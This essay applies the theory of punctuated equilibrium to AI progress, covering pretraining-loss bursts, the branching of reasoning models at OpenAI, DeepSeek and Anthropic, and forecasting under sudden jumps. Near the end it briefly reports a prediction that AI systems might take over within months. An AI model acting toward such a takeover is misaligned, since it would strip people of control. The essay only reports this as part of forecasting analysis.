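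This helps make sense of an explanation for OpenAI's break in *gw's Shortform* (2026), by a commenter on the forum LessWrong. The commenter, gw, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements and its computing power kept growing. Once the company solved the problem, it could use the improvements and the extra computing power at once. OpenAI's president had described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. By gw's estimate, five or six months separated Spud from the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders think the largest training runs take three or four months, so that would have been enough time for another round of scaling.

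gw doesn't claim that this is definitely right, only that other explanations should have to beat it. That seems fair. It accounts for the flat stretch as well as the steep one, and it predicts that progress will slow down again when the backlog runs out. The burst would then taper off, like the armour loss in Hunt's fossil sticklebacks. Some of the dating is guesswork, however.

The third possible cause is that AI has sped up research. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents must have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. He started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Progress may not speed up as much as researchers do, though. Someone who spends half of a ten-hour job writing code and half waiting for experiments would still need 5.6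 hours if the coding went eight times as fast. Extra researcher time also doesn't provide more chips for experiments.

Timing can help separate this cause from the others. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread still running in late 2026, examines each company's best scores on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up only once, with fairly steady progress before and after. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up, so nostalgebraist questions whether they explain Anthropic's. A simpler explanation is that both companies benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that Anthropic did so later.

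That is a strong argument about the index, although similar effects can have different causes and the data are sparse. It doesn't apply to OpenAI's loss, because reinforcement learning after pretraining can't change that. The main possible explanations for the 2026 fall in loss are the backlog and AI-assisted research. We can't use the dates to choose between them, because coding agents had also become much better by February 2026. Lorica reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods, with AI contributing, could come as early as 2027. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that he doesn't think AI was mainly responsible for the 2026 fall.

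Developers could provide better evidence. A developer could train one model with last year's recipe and this year's computation, and another with this year's recipe and last year's computation, and publish all the losses. It could also record when researchers first found each improvement. If most of the ideas behind the 2026 models date from 2024 and 2025, the backlog explains the burst. If researchers found most of them in the months just before each run, and found them faster than they used to, AI assistance becomes much more likely. Because a backlog can only shrink, continued steepening over several more base models would also favour AI assistance.

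### Verdicts

| Series | Stasis before? | Burst? | Unbranched? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Probably, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5 | Much faster since February 2026, but not over | Yes in the loose sense, no in the strict sense | The closest match to punctuated gradualism, still incomplete |
| Anthropic's scores on the capability index | No, they were rising steadily | About twice as fast since late 2025, but not over | Doubtful, because the largest model changed from Opus to Mythos | Acceleration, perhaps with a change of line |
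| OpenAI's models on ARC-AGI-3 | Unknown, because the test was new | Probably, though the series has only three points | Yes in the loose sense, no in the strict sense | A jump, but the pattern is undetermined |
| Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index | No | Little remains of the jump within either name | No, the two names exist side by side | A switch between parallel lines |
| TasteVal | No | No, efficiency doubled at a constant rate | Not needed for the comparison | Steady growth |

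## Jumps that came with a new line of models

Reasoning models are the best evidence that sudden gains in AI can come from branching. In Epoch AI's analysis, they started with a jump over other models. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 as the first in a new series alongside its GPT models.

### What branching predicts

A developer whose model has millions of users has good reasons not to change it drastically. A new training method may make the model slower, more expensive or worse at everyday tasks, and nobody knows beforehand how well it will work. The developer can more safely try the method in a side line with few users while continuing the main line. If the method works, the side line improves quickly and the developer extends the method to its other models. This resembles Eldredge and Gould's account, in which a small population changes fast at the edge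 of its species' range and later spreads into its ancestor's territory.

This account predicts that the developer will keep improving the old line after the new one appears, that the new ability will appear first in the side line, and that the old line will acquire it later or disappear. If change were unbranched, the new model would replace the old one. Both punctuated equilibrium and punctuated gradualism predict that the new form will change little afterwards.

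### OpenAI's split

OpenAI (2024) said it was "resetting the counter back to 1" for o1 and would also keep developing GPT models. It expected GPT-4o, its main model at the time, to remain better for many common uses in the near term. The early version, o1-preview, could not browse the web or accept files, and OpenAI at first limited paying ChatGPT users to 30 messages a week.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares GPT-4o with o1-preview and with the fuller o1, which was still in development:

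| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces rating (competitive programming) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| MMLU (exam in 57 subjects) | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

The jump was largest in mathematics and programming. Scores on MMLU had little room to improve, and OpenAI's human raters did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some ordinary language tasks.

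Giving GPT-4o more attempts did not produce the same gain. When OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each AIME problem, GPT-4o's score rose only to 13.4%, while o1's rose to 83.3%. OpenAI quotes 13% and 83% in its product announcement, which appear to be these majority-vote figures.

Progress within the new line was smooth, though. On OpenAI's graphs, o1's AIME accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of the computation used in training, and with the logarithm of the computation used on each problem. The jump in the table compares GPT-4o with a point partway up o1's curve. Of the 65 points, about 35 came between GPT-4o and o1-preview, and the other 30 between o1-preview and o1.

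The old line continued, as the branching account predicts. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4.5, a larger general model released in February 2025, scored 36.7% on the same exam, well above GPT-4o but only about half of o1's score. However, reasoning models kept improving faster than the others, so OpenAI's history includes the split that punctuated equilibrium requires but not the period of little change that should follow it.

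It is less clear whether the two lines shared weights. GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, as expected if they shared a base model, but different base models could also have similar losses. A smaller branch is better documented. OpenAI started from o1's weights and trained a version for programming contests, which reached a Codeforces rating of 1,807.

### The same ability without a split

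Anthropic put reasoning into its main line in February 2025 because, according to *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, reasoning should be part of a leading model rather than a separate one. Users could turn "extended thinking" on or off, and developers could limit how many tokens the model spent on it. Anthropic stressed that the setting gives the same model more time and does not switch to another.

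Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a cleaner comparison than OpenAI's, because it uses the same weights with and without extended thinking. In Anthropic's table of scores, the previous model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 16.0% on AIME 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 23.3% in standard mode and 61.3% with extended thinking, so 38 points of the 45-point gain came from turning thinking on. Research & Development World also reports a score of 80.0%, which Anthropic obtained by running several attempts in parallel. On a test of following instructions, thinking raised the score only from 90.8% to 93.2%.

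OpenAI's gain on AIME was larger, but that is weak evidence that splitting works better, because Anthropic had focused less on competition problems and more on the tasks businesses use its models for.

Anthropic described the standard mode of Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the two models belong to one line in a loose sense. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card* mentions training data from as late as November 2024, after the older model's release, so Anthropic did more than add a thinking mode. Anthropic did not say whether the new model inherited the old one's weights.

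Thinking then went from optional to standard in the line. In several Claude models from 2026, including Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, it is off unless a developer turns it on. Anthropic says it is on by default in Claude 5 and later models. Sonnet 5.5 returns an error if a developer tries to disable it, although Anthropic describes a separate setting that can limit thinking to the pauses between tool calls.

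### DeepSeek's two lines

DeepSeek's models are the clearest example of branching in the strict sense, because the Chinese developer published their weights and described its methods. It trained two models from one base: V3, a general model from December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model from January 2025. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned by reinforcement learning alone, without the usual worked examples. During that training, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

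DeepSeek updated both lines during 2025 and then combined them in V3.1, which has a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode. Its published AIME 2024 scores are:

| | General line | Reasoning line |
|---|---|---|
| First versions | 39.2% (V3, December 2024) | 79.8% (R1, January 2025) |
| Updates | 59.4% (March 2025) | 91.4% (May 2025) |
| Combined model, V3.1 (August 2025) | 66.3% (non-thinking) | 93.1% (thinking) |

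The general line gained 20 points in three months while it was still separate from the R1 line. DeepSeek attributed the general line's progress in reasoning to reinforcement-learning techniques borrowed from R1. Even the original V3 had learned partly from examples written by an early model of the R1 type, so measuring from its score of 39.2% understates the difference the new method made. The ability therefore spread from the R1 line to the general line well before the two rejoined, and rejoining them brought little further gain.

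### Lines that rejoin

OpenAI merged its lines less completely, putting separate models under one name. In August 2025, almost eleven months after o1-preview, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) presented the new release as a "unified system". The *GPT‑5 system card* describes two main models and a router, a program that chooses which of them answers each question. It lists the fast model as the successor to GPT-4o and the thinking model as the successor to o3. OpenAI planned to combine their abilities in a single model later.

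Developers can rejoin lines in this way because they can combine methods without combining weights. DeepSeek trained the original V3 base further and taught it to answer in the ways of both V3 and R1, rather than averaging the two models' weights. In biological terms, it went back to the common ancestor and produced a new descendant with the traits of both branches, which no animal population can do.

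Separate species seldom merge again, and according to Futuyma, this separation keeps interbreeding from erasing a new form. In *The many ways toward punctuated evolution* (2024), Duran-Nebreda, Vidiella and colleagues think quick and lasting change in form can hardly happen without speciation.

AI developers do not have that problem. A promising checkpoint stays unchanged until someone deletes it, and contact with other models does not dilute it. The split at OpenAI mainly protected the old model, whose users would otherwise have had a slower replacement with fewer features. If that is why OpenAI split its line, other developers could plausibly get a similar gain without splitting theirs.

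The order of events suggests that branching plays a limited role. OpenAI tried the method in a side line before anyone had shown that a commercial reasoning model would work well. Anthropic released its version five months later, after o1 had demonstrated the gain. Developers may branch while a method is unproven and stop once they know what it can do. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on only one company that went first, and another might have put the first reasoning model straight into its main line.

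Because they rejoined, OpenAI's two lines also look more like diverging populations of one species than like two species. The comparison is imperfect here too, because the reasoning ability spread when the lines came together instead of disappearing. Many side lines in the fossil record did disappear. Duran-Nebreda and colleagues describe graptolites, small colonial sea animals, in which long-lived stem lineages repeatedly produced short-lived new species. OpenAI has since retired o1-preview from its service for developers and marked o1 for retirement, but the method those models introduced remains in use.

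Whether this history looks branched depends on how often one samples it. Someone who looked only at GPT-4o in the summer of 2024 and GPT-5 a year later would see a large leap within one product line, while someone who sampled monthly would see two lines. This is the reverse of the usual difficulty with plankton, where a replacement from outside can look like a change within one population.

### Older accounts of technological change

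Economists and management researchers had theories of punctuated change in technology long before language models. In *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* (1990), Philip Anderson and Michael Tushman studied the histories of cement, glass and minicomputers. They described a cycle in which a breakthrough starts a period of competition between rival designs, one design becomes the standard, and companies improve it in small steps until the next breakthrough. They found that the standard was never the original breakthrough.

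Reasoning models fit much of this cycle. After o1, developers tried separate series, a router between two models, and single models with adjustable thinking. Anthropic and DeepSeek both settled on the single model, which differs from o1's original form. But the cycle's final stage, slow improvement of a settled design, has not arrived, since progress sped up. The theory describes the pace of change and the competition between designs, and it doesn't require a lineage to split.

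Daniel Levinthal made splitting central in *The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change* (1998). He says a technology "speciates" when someone applies it to a new use. The device may hardly change at that moment, but the new users value different things and may have more money to spend, so development can diverge quickly. His main example is wireless, which went from laboratory apparatus to telegraphy, then to voice communication and broadcasting. Sometimes the new form becomes good enough to displace the old one in its original use.

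Levinthal's theory is the closest older one to the branching account, but in it a new use comes first and the technical change follows, whereas o1 began with a new way of training. Coding assistants fit the theory better. When Anthropic introduced Claude Code, a tool that lets its model edit and test programs, it said that it wanted to learn how developers used the model and use what it learned to improve later models. The new use thus influenced development, much as Levinthal proposed. But Anthropic planned to apply those lessons to its existing line of models, so a new use can redirect a line without splitting it.

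### Punctuated equilibrium applied to AI as a whole

Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, apply the theory to the whole history of the field. They divide it into five eras, named partly after geological ones:

| Era | Years | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Abiogenesis | 1943–1956 | The Dartmouth conference |
| Paleozoic | 1956–1986 | The collapse of expert systems |
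| Mesozoic | 1986–2012 | AlexNet, a network that recognised images |
| Cenozoic | 2012–2017 | The transformer |
| Generative AI | Since 2017 | |

Four shorter epochs make up the current era. A companion paper, *The Institutional Scaling Law* (Baciak and Cellucci, 2026), dates the starts of the last three to GPT-3 in June 2020, ChatGPT in November 2022 and o1 in September 2024.

Any history will look punctuated if one divides it at its most famous events. Finding out whether the intervals were quiet would require measuring change within them, and a great deal changed during the 26 years of the "Mesozoic" era. The choice of events is also uncertain. In the first paper's abstract, the last epoch opens with the "DeepSeek Moment" of January 2025, when Nvidia's market value fell by $589 billion after the release of R1, but in the paper's list of epochs it opens with o1. Baciak and Cellucci acknowledge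 that they drew up the scheme in retrospect and that its boundaries involve judgement.

They do offer a way to detect a punctuation. They take the share *p* of use that goes to each AI system in each setting and calculate the entropy of the distribution:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Entropy (*H*) is low when one system dominates and high when use is spread evenly. A punctuation occurs when *H* rises faster than a critical rate. Baciak and colleagues assert that *H* rose much faster than this at both the launch of ChatGPT and the DeepSeek Moment, but they do not set the critical rate or calculate *H* for either event, leaving calibration to future work.

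A more basic problem is that the measure counts only increases in *H*, so it would miss a sudden takeover by one system. If ten systems each have 10% of the market, *H* is 2.3. If one of them quickly takes 91% and the others keep 1% each, *H* falls to 0.5. Because the measure tracks use, a price cut could also trigger it with no change in what any model can do.

Baciak and colleagues use "speciation" to mean the separation of national AI systems, which differs from the splitting of a lineage. They score each system on capability, trust, affordability and compliance with national requirements, and weight the scores differently in different places. For example, a regulated European bank might care most about trust and compliance, and a Californian start-up about capability and cost. They argue that if the weights differ enough, the best system for each must differ too, and they call the resulting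 separation a mathematical necessity.

A split into two lines is necessary only if the four qualities trade off against one another. A system that scored highest on all four would be the best choice however they were weighted. Baciak and colleagues' conclusion therefore depends on their assumption that larger models are harder to trust and cost more to run, which may often be true. Even then, their argument concerns which product suits which customer. A developer could meet both sets of needs by adjusting one model, and the argument does not link a jump in capability to the point when two lines split.

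As independent support, they cite Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up around April 2024. But Epoch AI found one rising trend followed by a steeper one, with no standstill in either. None of the epoch boundaries falls within its 90% range for the date, March 2023 to August 2024, although o1 came just after. Even in this scheme, the main process since 2024 has been merging. The epoch that begins with o1 is called Symbiogenesis, after the fusion of separate organisms into one, because language models were being combined with search, memory and other tools.

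### Punctuated change in electronic components

M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, provide the measurement that the history of eras lacks. They collected about 1.74 million product records from the catalogues of two distributors of electronic components and chose 29 capabilities for close study, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each year, they took the value that separated the best 1% of products from the rest, and tracked the best such value so far. They counted a substantial advance whenever this frontier improved by more than about 26% between consecutive usable years of data.

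Of the 63 episodes of substantial advance identified, 49 (78%) lasted a single year. On average, 79% of the improvement over the three years starting with an advance came in the first year. The share of single-year episodes stayed between 72% and 83% as the threshold for a substantial advance was varied from about 12% to a doubling.

These figures are less striking than they seem, because rare events usually come singly. In a larger set of 204 capabilities, M'Hamdi and Jeong recorded 270 advances in 2,449 yearly observations, or about 11%. If every year had an independent 11% chance of an advance, 89% of episodes would last one year. The rate for the 29 capabilities may be different, but 78% doesn't suggest unusually short bursts. The 79% is also less striking than it seems, because each three-year window starts with a year chosen for its large gain. The frontier can also never fall, so even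 noisy progress looks like a series of steps.

The data count against steady growth of more than 26% a year, which would have produced long runs of advances. They support a history of occasional large gains, with smaller gains or none in between. M'Hamdi and Jeong also tested whether information about the surrounding market, such as competition between manufacturers, helped to predict the next advance. Adding this information made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 test years.

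The rest of the market could change while the frontier stayed flat. For one kind of programmable chip, the typical capacity of products in the lower three-quarters of the market fell by an average of about 36% in years without a frontier advance. Manufacturers were apparently adding smaller chips while the largest stayed the same size. AI developers do something similar when they release cheaper versions of a model, such as o1-mini, which OpenAI priced 80% below o1-preview.

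The study cannot show how much branching occurred, if any. M'Hamdi and Jeong define punctuated equilibrium as lasting performance levels interrupted by concentrated advances, and their frontier combines products from many manufacturers without tracing which product came from which.

### A name for the pattern without the splitting

All three 2026 papers use "punctuated equilibrium" for sudden change of any kind, which is the usage Jablonski objected to. This usage obscures whether a sudden gain came with a split in the line of models, a question that can be answered for the reasoning models. OpenAI and Anthropic both saw a sudden gain in mathematics, but only OpenAI split its line.

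Duran-Nebreda and colleagues, including Niles Eldredge, propose calling any step-like pattern "punctuated evolution" and keeping "punctuated equilibria" for the theory about species. They worry that researchers who borrow the older term as a metaphor will repeat the old arguments about the fossil record in new fields. The distinction is sensible, and most claims about AI would be more accurate if they used the broader term.

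The broader name has its own risks. In *On the multiscale dynamics of punctuated evolution* (2024), Duran-Nebreda, Bentley and colleagues apply it to subjects including mass extinctions, languages, kinship systems and stone tools. Their definition also includes a cause, feedback between processes at different scales, and a step in a graph doesn't establish that cause. They also discuss descent, using a family tree of cornets, the brass instruments. Cornet designs mostly descended from earlier ones, but they borrowed from one another far more than many living things do. They warn that family trees of technology must allow for such borrowing. A tree of DeepSeek's two lines would have to do so too.

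The group also has a model in which steps appear inside a single population with no split at all. It assumes that a trait's chance of passing to the next generation depends both on how good it is and on how common it already is. A new variant that starts with one individual in a population of *N* can then spread only if it improves the trait by at least

Δ*z* = (*J* − 1) ln *N* / β

where β is the strength of selection for higher values and *J* measures how much being common helps. With β = 1 and *J* = 1.2, the minimum improvement is about 1.4 units in a population of a thousand and 2.8 in a population of a million. Smaller improvements keep failing, so the population stays the same until a large one arrives.

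## What each pattern implies for forecasts

A forecaster can extend the past trend of a line of AI models, allow for bursts of progress within that line, or watch for a new line that might overtake it. These approaches correspond roughly to phyletic gradualism, punctuated gradualism and punctuated equilibrium. They require different measurements and give very different amounts of warning.

### Three rules

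Suppose capability doubles every seven months, and a forecaster worries about a level eight times that of today's best model. By the trend rule, that level is three doublings away, which leaves 21 months to prepare. The forecaster only has to keep testing new releases on the same tasks and compare the results with the trend line. One release far from the line may be noise, but several in a row on the same side would show that the rule had failed.

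If the line can also have bursts worth two extra doublings each, one burst tomorrow would cut the 21 months to seven, and two would leave no time. Test scores change only after a burst has happened, so forecasters have to look for possible causes, such as computing power that a developer owns but has not yet used for pretraining, or improvements that researchers have found but not yet combined. Checkpoints can also change internally while their scores are flat, as small networks do during training plateaus. Nearly all of this information is private, so a developer might get months of warning and everyone else almost none. A long period without bursts would count against the rule, but the evidence would build slowly. If bursts come once every two years on average, there is a 14% chance of seeing none in four years and a 5% chance of seeing none in six.

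A forecaster applies the third rule by watching experimental models with few users, especially ones that are unusually good at one thing and mediocre at others. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, was far better than GPT-4o at competition mathematics on the day it came out. Outsiders therefore had no warning of that ability, but they had almost eleven months' notice before OpenAI combined its reasoning and general models in GPT-5. The rule fails if large gains keep arriving in main lines that have not split, as reasoning did at Anthropic.

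No single measure is enough for all three rules. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a forecaster who tracked only loss would have missed OpenAI's reasoning line. The 2026 break in OpenAI's loss would not have been visible from capability indices alone.

METR hypothesizes that this second mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while a benchmark may let a model write at length before it answers.

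### A worked example

Take an invented model family whose capability doubles every seven months. In addition, bursts arrive at random, on average once in two years, and each adds two doublings at once. Over two years, the steady growth alone gives 24/7, or about 3.4, doublings. If the bursts are independent of one another, the chance of exactly *n* of them in two years is *e*⁻¹/*n*!, which gives:

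| Bursts in two years | Chance | Total doublings | Growth in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 3.4 | 11-fold |
| 1 | 37% | 5.4 | 43-fold |
| 2 | 18% | 7.4 | 172-fold |
| 3 | 6% | 9.4 | 689-fold |
| 4 or more | 2% | 11.4 or more | At least 2,750-fold |

The number of bursts has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Each burst adds two doublings, so the total has a mean of 5.4 doublings and a standard deviation of 2.

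Suppose a forecaster who doesn't know about bursts has a ten-year record containing five of them, the expected number. Capability doubled about 27 times over that period, or once every 4.4 months, so the forecaster predicts 5.4 doublings over the next two years. That mean is correct, but the forecaster's range around it will probably be far too narrow. Ten years contain five two-year periods, so the average of those periods is uncertain by only 2/√5, or about 0.9 doublings. A 95% range based on that figure runs from 3.7 to 7.2. This excludes the outcomes with no burst and with two, so the range will contain the actual result only 37% of the time instead of 95%.

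A longer record would narrow the range further without making the next two years any more predictable. The variation among past two-year periods is a more useful guide for the forecaster, but most model families have existed for only one or two such periods, which is too few to measure it.

The mean is also a poor guide to the extremes. Average growth in capability is 216-fold, five times the growth with a single burst. About three-quarters of that average comes from the 8% of cases with three or more bursts. For anyone preparing for the most dangerous outcomes, those cases matter more than the middle of the range.

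Real bursts may not be independent. If they come from a backlog of unused improvements, as gw suggests for OpenAI, each burst uses up the backlog and makes another less likely for a while, so the spread is smaller than in the example. If AI speeds up AI research, each burst makes the next more likely and the spread is larger.

### Misses in both directions

A forecast based on a trend can go wrong quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited a forecast after less than two months. In January 2026, the best model on METR's software tasks had a time horizon of about five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Claude Opus 4.6 then came out two and a half months after its predecessor, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours.

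Cotra expected growth from 5 hours to 24 over the whole year, which is 2.3 doublings. A single release raised the estimate from 5 hours to 12, which is 1.3 doublings, or more than half of the expected growth. But METR's 95% range for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the jump may have been much smaller or much larger than the estimate suggests. Cotra does not take the 12-hour figure literally either, though the forecast already seemed much too conservative.

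Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and expect a burst that does not come. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. Developers scaled up reinforcement learning and carried out several training runs much larger than GPT-4's. The horizon doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 historically, but it made no very large jumps. A cause that looks sufficient for a burst may therefore speed up progress only modestly.

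### How often technologies jump

The history of other technologies might provide a base rate for sudden jumps. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), Katja Grace and colleagues examined 38 trends, from the speed of messages across the Atlantic to the height of buildings. They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, minus the years the jump took. If a measure had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it had made 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

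Researchers found 88 discontinuities, each equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. Ten events produced jumps of more than a century that clearly broke with a well-established trend. Nuclear weapons, for example, advanced the energy released per weight of explosive by about 7,000 years of progress. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one of these larger jumps. The researchers treat these frequencies as a loose upper bound because they picked trends that seemed likely to contain discontinuities.

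The survey found no ten-year discontinuity in either of its two AI trends, the rating of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in image recognition when AlexNet appeared in 2012. For AlexNet, the survey had only two earlier years of competition data.

Measuring jumps in years of normal progress makes them very hard to find in a fast-moving field. Each burst in the worked example is worth 14 months of normal progress, so none would count, even though two of them together could multiply capability 16-fold overnight. With a doubling time of seven months, a ten-year discontinuity would require capability to rise about 145,000-fold at once. The survey is good evidence against jumps on that scale, but it provides little evidence about the smaller bursts that matter for AI forecasts. Jumps appear more often when the threshold is lower. Large, clear jumps made up 1.4% of new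 data points in the survey, while M'Hamdi and Jeong, who counted any gain of more than about 26% in their catalogues of electronic components, found one in about 11% of yearly observations.

Discontinuities were also more common in features of products, such as the size of a ship (4.6 per trend on average), than in measures close to a product's purpose (0.3). This may be a reason to expect fewer jumps in broad capability than on individual benchmarks, though the 0.3 average comes from only six trends.

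In several cases, progress stayed faster after a jump rather than giving way to stasis. Aircraft speed records rose by 16 miles per hour each year before a jump in 1956 and by 129 a year after it. Book production in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years afterwards. A forecaster who sees a jump therefore shouldn't assume that the old rate will return.

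### The assumption of approximate continuity

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts the default chance of a large jump quite low and finds the arguments that AI differs from other technologies uncompelling, though not decisively so. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), the AI researcher Paul Christiano surveyed such arguments in 2018 and also found them weak.

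"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" describes how Google DeepMind approaches safety research. One of its basic assumptions is approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly with computation, data and research effort. Shah and colleagues make no assumption about how fast capabilities grow over calendar time. If they are right about continuity, a developer can prepare safeguards for the next few steps in capability, rather than for any capability that might ever appear.

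They can accept sudden gains that are rare, confined to a narrow ability, and too small to take a model from useless to reliable in one step. The jump from GPT-4o to o1 probably met these conditions, because it was large in mathematics and small in general knowledge.

Their evidence that broad capabilities behave this way is fairly good. They cite Gadre and colleagues, who predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computation. They also cite Owen, whose predictions for broad benchmarks could be off by up to 20 points after a tenfold increase in computation, enough to hide a sizeable jump. In the research on emergent abilities, they found only a few leaps from chance to above 90%, and the two they describe both came with about ten times as much training computation.

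Shah and colleagues also describe how the assumption might fail. A fundamentally different way of building AI could progress at its own rate, and they would then have to rethink their whole approach. A radically new training technique for the current kind of AI could also cause a jump, which they consider unlikely but do not rule out. They also worry that someone outside a company might discover a technique that suddenly improves models already in use. The software behind GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a model's performance can change without new training.

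Automated AI research could make capabilities jump within a short time, but Shah and colleagues say the assumption would still hold because research effort would have jumped too.

This makes the assumption hard to disprove. Anyone can count the operations in a training run, but there is no agreed unit of research effort, especially when AI systems supply much of it. A defender could explain any jump by an unmeasured rise in effort, much as palaeontologists once explained any gap in the fossils by missing rock. A fair test would require developers to record their inputs before they knew the results. Cotra and Denain's finding that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 can't confirm or disprove the assumption, because OpenAI has published its models' dates but not their inputs.

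Progress that is continuous in this sense can also be extremely fast. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, said that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause.

### Forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its published forecasts three times in 2026. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI good enough that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and felt "somewhat more confident" in them.

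A much larger revision came less than three months later. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. At about that point, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

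Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Either something unlikely happened, METR's estimate is too high, or the model's range was too narrow. METR would not have been surprised by any overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the old one.

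They then kept only the model runs that matched the new estimate, which gave a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. When they also required a smaller speed-up in May, the forecast moved later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between methods is less reassuring than it looks, because several rely on the same recent speed-up at the same company.

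Forecasts depend heavily on whether the acceleration compounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if it does, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But nostalgebraist notes that the industry's leading edge did not double its pace twice. If Anthropic sped up only because it was late to adopt the reasoning methods OpenAI already had, its progress should continue at the new rate without accelerating further.

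It will take time to tell whether the pace of progress is steady at a faster rate or still accelerating. At twice the old pace, a developer makes two years of old-style progress in one year and four in two years. If the pace starts at double and then doubles again every year, the developer makes 2.9 years of old-style progress in one year and 8.7 in two. After one year, the gap between the two forecasts is still smaller than METR's uncertainty about the present rate. After two years the gap would be obvious, but by then a warning might be of little use.

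Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. On this view, a sudden jump in capability could still affect society gradually.

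They are less convinced than the AI Futures Project that automated research is close. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on open-ended work and its performance on tasks whose results are easy to check, which most tests of automated research use. In their first trials, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written. Naam reports a similar gap inside companies. For the same models, task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times those OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times those Google measured.

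These findings are a good reason to doubt forecasts that treat a benchmark as a measure of real work. They are weaker evidence against a burst, because ability at open-ended work could also rise quickly from a low level. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their trials with newer models. If reviewers began to accept the agents' papers, that would largely settle this part of the disagreement. Their broader claim would be seriously weakened if medicine or government changed as fast as the models did.

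### Where the analogy breaks down

Engineers work towards a chosen goal, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they would be useful. Shah and colleagues argue that working towards a goal should make progress smoother, because researchers divide a large problem into many smaller ones whose breakthroughs come at different times. If overall capability were the average of 25 equally important abilities that jumped independently, its spread would be a fifth of a single ability's. But a larger pretraining run or a new training method can improve many abilities at once, and averaging then smooths progress much less. Goals also make some jumps easier to anticipate, since developers tend to work on whatever a prominent test measures.

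AI developers adopt one another's improvements all the time, whereas animal species seldom acquire traits from one another. For every year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han found a new public recipe that combined that year's known improvements. A burst of progress in one company's models is therefore a warning that other companies' models may soon make similar gains. For example, reasoning models from DeepSeek and Anthropic followed o1 within five months. Neither theory of species gives a reason to expect unrelated lineages to change in the same way so soon after one another.

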